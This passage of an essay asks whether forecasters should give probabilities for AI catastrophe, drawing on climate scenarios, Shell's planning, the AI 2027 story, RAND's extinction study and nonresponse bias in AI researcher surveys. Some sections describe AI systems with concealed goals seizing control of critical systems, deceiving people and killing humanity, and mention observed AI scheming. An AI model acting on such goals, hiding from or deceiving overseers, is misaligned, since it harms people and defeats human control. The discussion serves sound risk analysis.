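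According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, other users also counted scenarios or spread the odds evenly over the whole range. Most just used fewer scenarios, typically two or three, although the IPCC had published forty and highlighted six. Users mainly wanted the emissions figures and paid little attention to the storylines, which weakened the original defence of publishing without probabilities. A story about a world that turns inward has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say what a 20% chance of it would mean, but anyone can define the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed 30 billion tonnes. Parson's team concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly supplies one or two quantities, as these had come to do.

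### How 8.5 became business as usual

In 2011, climate modellers replaced the scenarios of 2000 with four "representative concentration pathways". Each was numbered by the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100. The modellers again attached no probabilities. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, but its developers had described it as a kind of business as usual. Climate scientists also had a good technical reason to use it often, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. Many papers and news stories then presented its results as what would happen if the world carried on as before.

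Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this habit in *Nature* in January 2020. To follow RCP8.5, they wrote, the world would have to increase its coal use fivefold by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, whereas stories based on RCP8.5 often gave a figure of nearly 5°C. They worried that people who mistake an extreme outcome for the expected one may decide the problem is out of control and stop trying to solve it. They wanted researchers to attach likelihoods to scenarios, and they judged RCP8.5 highly unlikely.

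Some scientists objected, including Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues, who replied in *PNAS* later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that the pathway was still the best guide up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use, while emissions from fossil fuels were already heading below the pathway. Others pointed out that thawing permafrost could push concentrations towards those in RCP8.5 even if people burned less coal. In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus had used a survey of economists on future growth to estimate a more than 35% chance that concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5.

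The gap between "highly unlikely" and "more than 35%" is arguably a reason to give odds. Christensen's team had published its growth estimates, so critics could see which assumption to dispute, whereas the label "business as usual" conveyed a high probability without giving readers an assumption to challenge.

Later work moved towards Hausfather and Peters's view. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the standard pathways with five sets of probabilistic emissions simulations from four models. The results suggested that the successor to RCP8.5 was unlikely for the second half of the century. The IPCC's 2021 report also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent changes in the energy sector. The use of RCP8.5 still had political consequences. In May 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that cited federal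 agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misleading science.

Van Vuuren and colleagues circulated the design of the next set of scenarios in 2025 and published it in 2026. They dropped the 8.5 level as implausible because renewable energy had become cheap and many governments had adopted climate policies. Their new high scenario is meant to explore serious risks while staying within what they consider plausible, and a medium one follows current policies. They still did not give the scenarios numerical probabilities. Readers can now tell which scenario resembles the present course, which was the information most often missing before. They still can't tell how much more likely that scenario is than the high one.

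### Four storylines and a car that won't start

Energy analysts had also turned from forecasts to scenarios. *Energy scenario choices* (Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues) dates the shift to the 1980s, and *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) explains that such scenarios offer plausible pathways, not the most probable ones. The forecasts had a poor record. For example, Morgan notes in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that US government forecasters kept moving the year in which they expected China to overtake America in energy use earlier, and China still overtook it sooner than they predicted.

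In 2008, Morgan and the energy researcher David Keith argued that scenarios without probabilities usually make people more overconfident. Adding detail makes a story seem more probable, although each detail is one more thing that could turn out differently. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result. A reader who has studied four detailed futures may feel that they cover all the possibilities.

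A 1978 experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each kind of cause. One group saw a list of six kinds, such as the battery and the ignition, and attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the list with three of the six removed. Those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14% because they mostly failed to notice what was missing.

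Morgan also answers the complaint that a scenario is too specific to have a probability. An exact line on a graph of future energy use has practically no chance of coming true, but an analyst can give odds for a region around it. He says nobody needs to make a prediction if the decision doesn't depend on it. If the decision does depend on it but no useful prediction is possible, he recommends looking for policies that work in many futures or that people can adopt in stages, much as Lempert's team does.

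### Who answers questions about energy costs?

Energy researchers have also asked experts for probabilities directly, usually about the future cost of a technology. Aimee Curtright, Morgan and Keith published one such survey on solar power in 2008. Eighteen experts took part, but only 14 gave detailed estimates of price and efficiency under four policies. Ahmed Abdulla, Inês Azevedo and Morgan published a similar survey of 16 experts on small nuclear reactors in 2013. The experts' middle estimates of the cost of the smaller of two designs ranged from $4,000 to $16,300 per kilowatt. Neither paper's summary gives the number of experts who declined to take part.

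Experts who didn't take part could easily have changed such results. When Laura Díaz Anadón, Gregory Nemet and Elena Verdolini pooled three nuclear surveys in 2013, they found that experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did. If industry experts tended not to respond to a survey, its results would make reactors look cheaper. Verdolini and other colleagues reviewed the energy surveys in 2018, but focused on survey methods and expected costs, so it remains hard to say how often experts refuse.

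Wind power has better data on expert forecasts. In 2015, Ryan Wiser and colleagues sent a survey to 482 specialists, and 163 answered. That response rate of 34% was about twice ESPAI's in 2023. The 22 respondents the team had identified as leading experts expected larger cost reductions than the rest. A second survey, published in 2021, had 140 respondents. By then, costs had fallen much faster than the first group had predicted, and the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones.

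The solar experts had also been too cautious. Only seven of the 18 gave a better than even chance that any kind of solar panel would cost 30 cents per watt or less by 2030, but panels were selling for less than that before 2020. If RCP8.5 had been published with odds from these experts, those odds would probably have overstated the chance of a future that ran on coal. But writing down a probability lets others see when it was wrong and revise it, as Wiser's team did after five years.

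### When the forecaster is also a decision-maker

Some of the scenario authors' reasons apply poorly to AI. A storyline's vague boundaries make it hard to give a probability for a detailed account of an AI takeover, but human extinction by 2100 is a clearly defined event. The claim that social futures have no probabilities is no stronger for AI than it was for emissions. The scenario authors also had an advantage over someone like Hassabis, because they published quantities that others could check and use. Wigley and Raper could calculate with 35 scenarios, although they had to invent the weights, whereas nobody can calculate with a risk described only as "non-zero".

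The point about human choices is stronger for AI than for the climate. Parson's team thought a forecast could undermine itself only if it strongly influenced its readers and they strongly influenced world emissions. Few readers of an emissions scenario have that much power. But a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and journalists ask their chief executives, among others, for a P(doom). When Altman or Hassabis gives a probability of catastrophe, he is partly predicting his own decisions.

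This can make a single figure dangerous to use. Suppose an expert thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% with strict regulation and 20% without it, and is 90% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If governments decide not to regulate because 3.8% seems too low to justify it, the risk by her estimate becomes 20%.

She can avoid the problem by publishing the 2% and the 20% instead of the 3.8%, as van Vuuren's team did when it gave ranges within each storyline. Christiano's warning about what would happen if people built superintelligence without better alignment is also conditional, but it includes no number. The method of Lempert's team also applies, at least to measures that governments can adopt in stages, such as monitoring AI companies or preparing to pause development. It helps less with a decision to build superintelligence, because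 people who lost control of it might not be able to adjust their policy.

A researcher who declines to give a P(doom) because the future depends on human choices could therefore answer a narrower question, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if companies kept their present methods and governments passed no new laws. Someone who also declines to answer that question must have another reason. The most likely one is the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give, which is that nobody has the evidence to support an answer.

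## What can a storyline without odds do, and where does it fail?

A researcher who thinks there is too little evidence for a probability of AI catastrophe can still describe how one might happen. Companies have used storylines of this kind in planning for half a century. The best-known tradition comes from Shell, whose method was borrowed for the emissions scenarios.

### Three miracles

In the late 1960s, Shell planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the company came to replace it. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work through the oil crises of the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. Managers learn to trust forecasts in quiet years, but forecasts fail at the big turning points, when a company most needs a warning.

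The first scenarios by Wack's team combined obvious uncertainties, such as fast or slow economic growth, and Shell's managers did not know how to use them. So the team studied the countries that would decide how much oil to pump. Saudi Arabia, for example, could not usefully spend the money it would earn by pumping as much as its customers wanted, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Wack called such conclusions "predetermined elements", meaning consequences of events that have already happened. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later.

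In September 1972, the team presented six scenarios in two families. In one family, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, oil stayed plentiful, as most managers expected. One of the scenarios in this second family, which the team called "three miracles", set out what plentiful oil would require. Explorers would have to find huge reserves in every oil region at once, the producing countries would have to deplete them willingly for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in any single region at 30%. If there were, say, four regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all four would be 0.8%.

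The embargo came in October 1973. Wack says Shell was ready for the crisis, though not for its timing. But he admits that no more than a third of its main decision-makers had acted on the 1972 scenarios.

*Living in the Futures* (2013), a history by former Shell employees Wilkinson and Kupers, gives the company's rule as "plausible, not probable". According to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, Shell avoided probabilities because they require a complete list of outcomes, which nobody can write for a distant future. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the scenario team in 1988, gives a second reason in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, where he calls experts' odds on unique events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". He compares scenarios to the conditions in a wind tunnel, where engineers can find out whether a model aircraft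 flies in a crosswind without knowing how often it will meet one.

Harford takes the example of a mainframe manufacturer from van der Heijden's 1996 book. The company never ran this kind of test. A scenario in which laptops and game consoles met the demand for computing would have shown its planners how badly the company could do, even without odds.

Neither of Shell's reasons adds much to the case against giving a P(doom). A complete list of outcomes is impossible for detailed futures but easy for extinction, since humanity will either be extinct by 2100 or not. Van der Heijden's complaint repeats the objection that there are no past cases to draw on. Shell also didn't strictly follow its own rule against giving odds. Wack calls the disruption family of scenarios "the most likely outcome", and by 1973 his team was telling managers that the disruption was certain, though not when it would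 come or how far prices would rise. Shell's most famous success is therefore poor evidence for storylines without odds, because the managers had been told which story to expect. Other companies gave odds openly. Millett (2014) recalls in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that planners from both General Electric and Shell went to the strategist Herman Kahn to learn about scenarios. General Electric later attached probabilities to its own scenarios.

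### Rain on snow

In *Storylines* (2018), Shepherd, Boyd and other climate scientists define a storyline more strictly, as a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of past events or plausible future ones, with no prior probability. They object to the usual way of getting probabilities, which is to run many climate models and count the results. The models share some errors, so the count isn't a reliable guide to the odds. When models disagree about storm paths, their average can also describe weather that none of them produces.

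Their opening example shows how to build a storyline. On 8 October 2011 a cold front reached Switzerland, and heavy snow fell in the Alps over the next two days. On 10 October a warm front followed, with a long, narrow band of very moist air behind it. Runoff from rain and melting snow caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Slopes facing south-east got more than three times as much rain and snow as those facing north-west, because of a local air circulation that the forecasting models had missed.

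To turn this into a story about the future, a scientist keeps the winds the same and warms the air. Air holds about 7% more moisture for each degree, so with 3°C of warming the same winds could bring roughly 22% more. Rain on snow should also become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. Frozen winter ground absorbs less water, which would make the flood worse, but colder snow takes more heat to melt, which would make it milder. The story includes some judgments about likelihood, such as "rarer in autumn", but the scientist gives no probability for the event itself.

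A storyline without odds helps people decide whether a particular plan would cope. Scientists and water managers on the upper Colorado River ran a version of van der Heijden's wind tunnel with better physics. They fed three regional climate simulations into a model of the water supply, with and without a legal arrangement for managing shortages. In the hot, dry storyline they also allowed for dust on the snow, beetle infestations and forest fires. The managers learned how far the arrangement would protect them in each case.

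Swiss civil-protection officials write three storylines of increasing severity for each kind of disaster. An event in a storyline can get a rough plausibility label, such as "worldwide at least one similar event occurred before". Writers can't use that label in stories about losing control of AI.

### Five futures and three ways to die

The British government's main attempt to describe the future of AI is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of a set of scenarios it wrote in 2023. For the original set, officials chose five uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They threw out the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most diverse and informative. The new set has six uncertainties and five scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two, and accelerates in the last,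 "Take-Off", until AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. In the summary of "Take-Off", AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems, and the summary stops where they "could cause severe harm".

The report treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope. Its reason is that more data and calculated probabilities can resolve risk but not uncertainty, a distinction like the one drawn by the economist Frank Knight. That is hard to reconcile with the update itself, since the office rewrote its scenarios because three years of data had changed the outlook. For example, the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A better reason would have been that the scenarios overlap. The office says the real future will include elements of each, so it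 makes little sense to divide 100% of the probability among them.

A careful reader can still infer some odds. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, yet according to the report's key findings, the market is "expected to remain highly concentrated". The office evidently thinks "Open Frontier" is less likely than not. It gives no similar hint about "Take-Off", though it says that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene. So an official can conclude that the government takes the possibility of such harm seriously, but can't tell how likely the government thinks it is.

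In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team doubted forecasts of extinction were any use to policymakers. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which an AI would clearly succeed.

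They examined three routes to extinction. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads were used. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had cut themselves off. The third route was heating the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't heat it enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and the world makes more than that weight of plastic each year.

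A reader can conclude that AI could physically cause human extinction, but that doing so would be extremely difficult. Vermeer goes further, saying that we shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That conclusion depends on the probability of catastrophe, which his team didn't want to estimate. Most people would agree if the chance were one in a million, but few would if it were one in three. RAND doesn't always avoid likelihoods. One of its newsletters summarises another set of scenarios under the title *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

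A commenter on the forum post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also objected that RAND's stories cover the last step, killing everyone, but leave out the most important one, an AI taking control of society. The commenter argues that an AI already in control could order people to make the weapons and take as long as it liked to wipe out humanity.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, begins with the loss of control. It is a detailed story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research until they build successors with goals of their own. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge. Alexander has defended giving probabilities for one-off events, but he and his co-authors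 gave none for either ending. They compared their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and said that telling the whole story had made them notice connections they would otherwise have missed.

AI 2027 was published with forecasts, including a spread of probabilities for when an AI would match the best programmers. 2027 was one of the most likely years, which is a weaker claim than many readers took from the title. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was 2028, and the group has since revised its dates. Readers can therefore argue with the timing in detail, but they have to look elsewhere for the chance of the deadly ending, or guess it.

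### An invasion of Poland

People who guess from a story tend to guess too high. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters and planners at a 1982 conference in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year.

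An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains the suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. They also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own, but 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the story more coherent, and people judge how likely a story is partly by how coherent it is.

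Readers can make the same mistake at every step of a long scenario. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 35% chance of happening. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so nobody should expect it to come true as written. This is a weak objection to the scenario, though, because an equally detailed story in which nothing goes wrong would be just as unlikely.

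The experiment also gives storytellers a partial defence. It shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. The 0.47% may have been too high for the pair of events, or the 0.14% may have been too low because the forecasters who saw the short question never thought of Poland. Shell's managers had underrated an oil crisis in much the same way, because they hadn't worked through what the producers wanted. A sensible way to use *AI 2027* would be to read it, put it aside, and then estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone by any route. The answer might reasonably be higher than before, but it should never be lower than the probability the reader gives the story.

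### The one in the middle

Readers put odds on scenarios even when the writers don't. By the mid-1970s Shell usually gave its managers three scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that this tempted them to take the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 Shell normally used two. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, which again gives an official a middle option to choose. Another official might treat all five as equally likely, as Wigley and Raper did with emissions scenarios, and give "Take-Off" a one-in-five chance. Both would be inferring odds that the set doesn't contain. The office added one of the new scenarios, the optimistic "Augmented Growth", partly to balance the risks with opportunities, a reason unrelated to its likelihood. Nobody seems to have tested what officials infer from such sets.

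The choice of stories can also hide a judgment about odds. Van der Heijden remarks that a worldwide nuclear war is not impossible but few organisations would plan for one. That may be sensible for an oil company. But a planner who leaves out the worst case as impractical has treated its probability as zero, and readers can't see this from the remaining scenarios.

Storylines are weakest at setting priorities. New York had good storylines about hurricanes. A 1995 study described how a storm surge would flood the city's transport system and named the South Ferry subway station as especially exposed. In 2009 the city opened a new station there, at about the same height as the old one, for about $550 million and with no serious flood protection. Hurricane Sandy filled it with water in 2012, and it didn't reopen until 2017, after repairs that cost about as much as building it. Yet just before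 the storm, the transit authority removed electrical signals from the tunnels it expected to flood, and most of the subway was running again within a week instead of perhaps a month. Shepherd and colleagues credit the earlier studies for this faster recovery.

The stories led to cheap action when the storm was days away, but not to expensive action in the seventeen years before it. Odds might have helped during those years. Suppose flood protection for the station had cost $55 million and would have prevented $550 million of damage. It would have been worth building if the chance of such a flood during the station's life was above 10%. A reader can't work out that chance from an account of water pouring down the stairs, however vivid. Shepherd's team would answer that people respond badly to figures for disasters they have never lived through. New York's record also supports them, because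 the city spent far more on flood defences once it had been flooded.

The same difficulty arises with Vermeer's advice to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. All three look worthwhile, and he points out that they would also guard against human mistakes. But his study gives little help to a government that can afford only one. It found that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction, which narrows the choice somewhat, but it didn't establish whether an AI would be more likely to try disease or greenhouse gases.

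### What a percentage leaves out

A government can't use a bare P(doom), such as Hubinger's 10%, to decide whether to watch laboratories or chemical plants either, whereas RAND's stories at least include both. Vermeer's team also worked out that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide from them, and a way to keep going after they were gone. Each of these is something to look for. Vermeer notes that developers have already seen AI capable of scheming and deception, so part of the third condition is no longer hypothetical.

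Dutch engineers use storylines to plan for extreme sea-level rise and to monitor how the risk changes. They broke the rise into its causes and described how each might develop. A later study used the same breakdown and arrived at higher figures, and the national flood programme ordered new research into what those figures would mean for the country's safety. If the original estimate had been a single number without a storyline, the engineers would have had more trouble seeing which part had changed.

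### Odds on three trajectories

Storylines and probabilities can be used together. The British scenarios overlap, but the three trajectories behind them don't, because by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or taken off. An expert could therefore give the chance of an eventual catastrophe on each trajectory and let readers decide how likely each trajectory is, much as van Vuuren's team let readers choose among emissions storylines. In this invented example, two ministers accept the same expert's figures.

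| Trajectory to 2030 | Expert's chance of catastrophe on it | Calm minister's odds | Worried minister's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 0.1% | 50% | 20% |
| Progress continues | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| Progress takes off | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | | 2.5% | 8.4% |

The ministers can see that they disagree only about the speed of progress. They can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. An event that is three times as likely if AI is taking off as it is otherwise should raise the calm minister's probability of a take-off from 10% to 25%, and her overall figure to about 5.4%. She can learn what to look for from a storyline, but she needs the odds to work out how far to change her estimate when she sees it. Forecasting panels already answer conditional questions of this sort.

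The expert still has to come up with the 20%, and someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts would refuse to. To be honest about such a figure, Derbyshire and colleagues suggest rating the amount of evidence behind a judgment separately from the judgment itself. The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias would both keep their 50%, but the fair coin would get a much higher evidence rating. The 20% in the table would get a very low one, and it accounts for 2 of the calm minister's 2.5 percentage points.

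## Does refusal bias surveys of AI risk?

If many AI researchers share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts and refuse to give probabilities, survey averages come only from colleagues who were willing to answer, and those colleagues may be unusually worried. Statisticians call the resulting error nonresponse bias. For an average, its size is:

bias = share who didn't answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who didn't)

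Suppose 100 researchers receive a questionnaire, 15 reply, and their average P(doom) is 10%. If the other 85 would have averaged 4%, the average for all 100 would be 4.9%. The survey's average is then 5.1 percentage points too high, which is the 85% nonresponse rate multiplied by the six-point gap between the two groups.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey by itself. If 15 of 100 researchers answer and average 10%, and the other 85 would also have averaged 10%, the survey gives the correct average for the whole group. A very high response rate limits the error, since five refusers out of 100 can't move the average by more than five points. Most surveys of AI researchers have low response rates, so their bias depends mainly on how much the refusers' average would have differed from the respondents'. The survey team can't calculate that difference without the refusers' answers.

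### Hubert Dreyfus declines

The best-documented refusal is in one of the earliest surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

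Their invitation asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that AI researchers promised far too much, did think so and declined. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. He objected to the survey's premise rather than to giving probabilities. If he had answered, he would presumably have said that superintelligence was a long way off, and perhaps that it posed little danger.

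| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two groups that replied most often were also the most worried. Those groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking, while most of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors probably didn't.

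Weighting each group by its number of replies gives an average of 17%, close to the published 18%. Weighting by the number of people invited gives about 12%, so uneven response rates raised the average by about five points.

The 12% isn't the true figure either. It gives the Greek association almost half the weight because the association has many members. The calculation also treats the people who didn't reply as if they agreed with the members of their own group who did. If the 45 people from the philosophy conference who didn't reply had all put the chance of catastrophe at zero, that group's mean would have been 9% instead of 18%.

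Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines sooner than their group's average. The one from the conference gave a year by which such machines were as likely as not that was nine years earlier than that group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. They also compared only dates, not estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anyone as hostile as Dreyfus was probably among the 25 who did not reply.

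Even sceptics who take part in a survey can be left out of its averages. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom reported the number of these answers but left them out of the average dates. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years, which isn't a realistic forecast but keeps the sceptics in the calculation.

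### Fifteen thousand people who never saw a question

ESPAI is much larger, and its organisers have published more about who took part. In 2023, 15,681 of the people they reached did not respond. Only 492 of those opened the survey and left without answering anything, while the other 97% never saw a question.

Some invitees may still have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation was vague, but it named members of the team and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of press. AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations and saw no clear effect on the response rate, though this was not a careful experiment. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so a smaller share of invitees could have come across the survey before.

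About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates what would happen if the least worried 5% had quit before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The three versions of the question had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%, so if refusal distorts these results much, it does so through people who never opened the survey.

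AI Impacts also argues from the low drop-out rate that few researchers avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction. If many had, others who disliked the questions just as much should have started the survey unawares and left when they reached them, but hardly anyone did. This is a good argument, but the team paid $50, or made an equivalent donation, for each completed survey, so someone who had already spent ten minutes on it had a reason to put up with a question they thought silly.

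### Who stayed away

To see whether respondents were typical, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

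These differences matter only if the groups also disagree about the risk. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, so inviting more people from industry would probably not have changed the median. Highly cited authors also gave similar answers to the rest, with 59.0% of them giving at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities had a higher median than others, 10%, so their lower response rate would make the survey slightly too optimistic.

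Length of experience has a clearer effect. Among people who had worked in their field for at least twenty years, 48.0% gave a probability of at least 5%. But even if every researcher had answered as this group did, the overall figure would have been only ten percentage points lower.

An assistant can look up all of these characteristics, but not people's opinions about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her "asking me to do more work". She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people, but they also suggest that seniority makes little difference to the answers.

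Mitchell's own refusal is hard to classify. She gave workload as her reason, but AI Impacts notes that people who say they lack time might have found it if they had been more worried.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. Grace and colleagues asked everyone how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. Fear of extinction probably wasn't why they spent fifteen minutes on the survey. They are also unlikely to have strong objections to P(doom), so similar researchers who didn't respond were probably just busy. That makes 5% a fairly trustworthy median for researchers who haven't thought much about the issue.

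It is less trustworthy for those who have. Their median was 9%, but this group includes both the people most eager to warn about AI and critics like Narayanan and Kapoor. If the first respond and the critics don't, 9% is higher than the median for the whole group.

### What the missing answers could change

Asked about long-run outcomes, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad ones at least a 10% chance. We can infer little from that figure alone about all 18,459 people the team reached, because 85% of them didn't answer. If none of those people would have given at least 10%, the share among everyone reached is 15% of 38%, or 5.7%. If all of them would have, it is 90.7%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, so the calculations that follow are illustrations rather than estimates.

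In 2024, AI Impacts offered people who didn't want to take part in a survey a link where they could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down, or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, although it considers even that unlikely.

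Suppose the 10% figure is right, all these refusers would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The refusers then make up 8.5% of everyone invited, and the share of all researchers who give at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes falls from 57.8% to 52.9%, which is still a majority. It drops below half if the refusers exceed about 16% of non-respondents. The experiment's two out of 12 is 17%, which would be just enough to remove the majority if taken literally. But 12 volunteers are far too few to settle this, and people who click on a link to explain a refusal probably have stronger opinions than those who delete the email.

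A refusal rate of 16% would mean that about 2,500 people declined on principle. Even if that included all 492 who opened the survey and left, another 2,000 would have had to guess its contents from a vague email and decline for the same reason. That seems like a lot, though it is not impossible for a survey that had been in the news.

The calculation also covers people like Hassabis, who say they have no probability to give. The formula for bias assumes that each missing person has an answer the survey failed to collect, but some may have none. Even if the same 10% of non-respondents had no P(doom), the share of researchers who give at least 5% would still be 52.9%, since people without a number can't be counted among those with a high one. However, it would be wrong to report that the other 47.1% think the risk is below 5%, because some of them would have no estimate.

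Another possibility is that worried people are somewhat more likely to reply than others. If those who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply, correcting for this would mean counting the 38 worried respondents in every hundred as 19. Adding the other 62 gives a total of 81, so the true share would be 19 out of 81, or 23%. The table shows the results for other ratios, with "worried" meaning at least 10% in the middle column and at least 5% in the last one.

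| How likely worried people were to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 17% | 31% |

The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster fails if worried researchers were only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers. The claim that a substantial minority see at least a 10% chance is much less sensitive to this bias. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, one researcher in six would hold that view.

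For comparison, the largest gap in participation that Grace and colleagues measured was between people inside and outside industry, a ratio of about 1.6. An opinion about extinction should affect participation less than that when the invitation doesn't mention the subject. Müller and Bostrom's survey had much larger gaps, and the response rate at the human-level AI conferences was six times that of the Greek association. But the most worried group in that survey was responding to the hosts of its own conferences, whereas few ESPAI respondents could have known the organisers.

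### Fives, zeros and twenties

Some respondents who wanted to decline may instead have entered a token answer just to get past a question. This is most likely with the question about long-run outcomes, which nobody could skip and which produced both the 38% and the 57.8% figures.

The effect depends on which number people with no opinion enter. 5% is a convenient choice because it seems neither complacent nor hysterical. If a tenth of all respondents had entered 5% for that reason, the share giving at least 5% among the rest would be 53%. If about 16% had done so, that share would be half. Zeros from people with no opinion would have the opposite effect. If they made up a tenth of the answers, the share giving at least 5% among the rest would be 64%.

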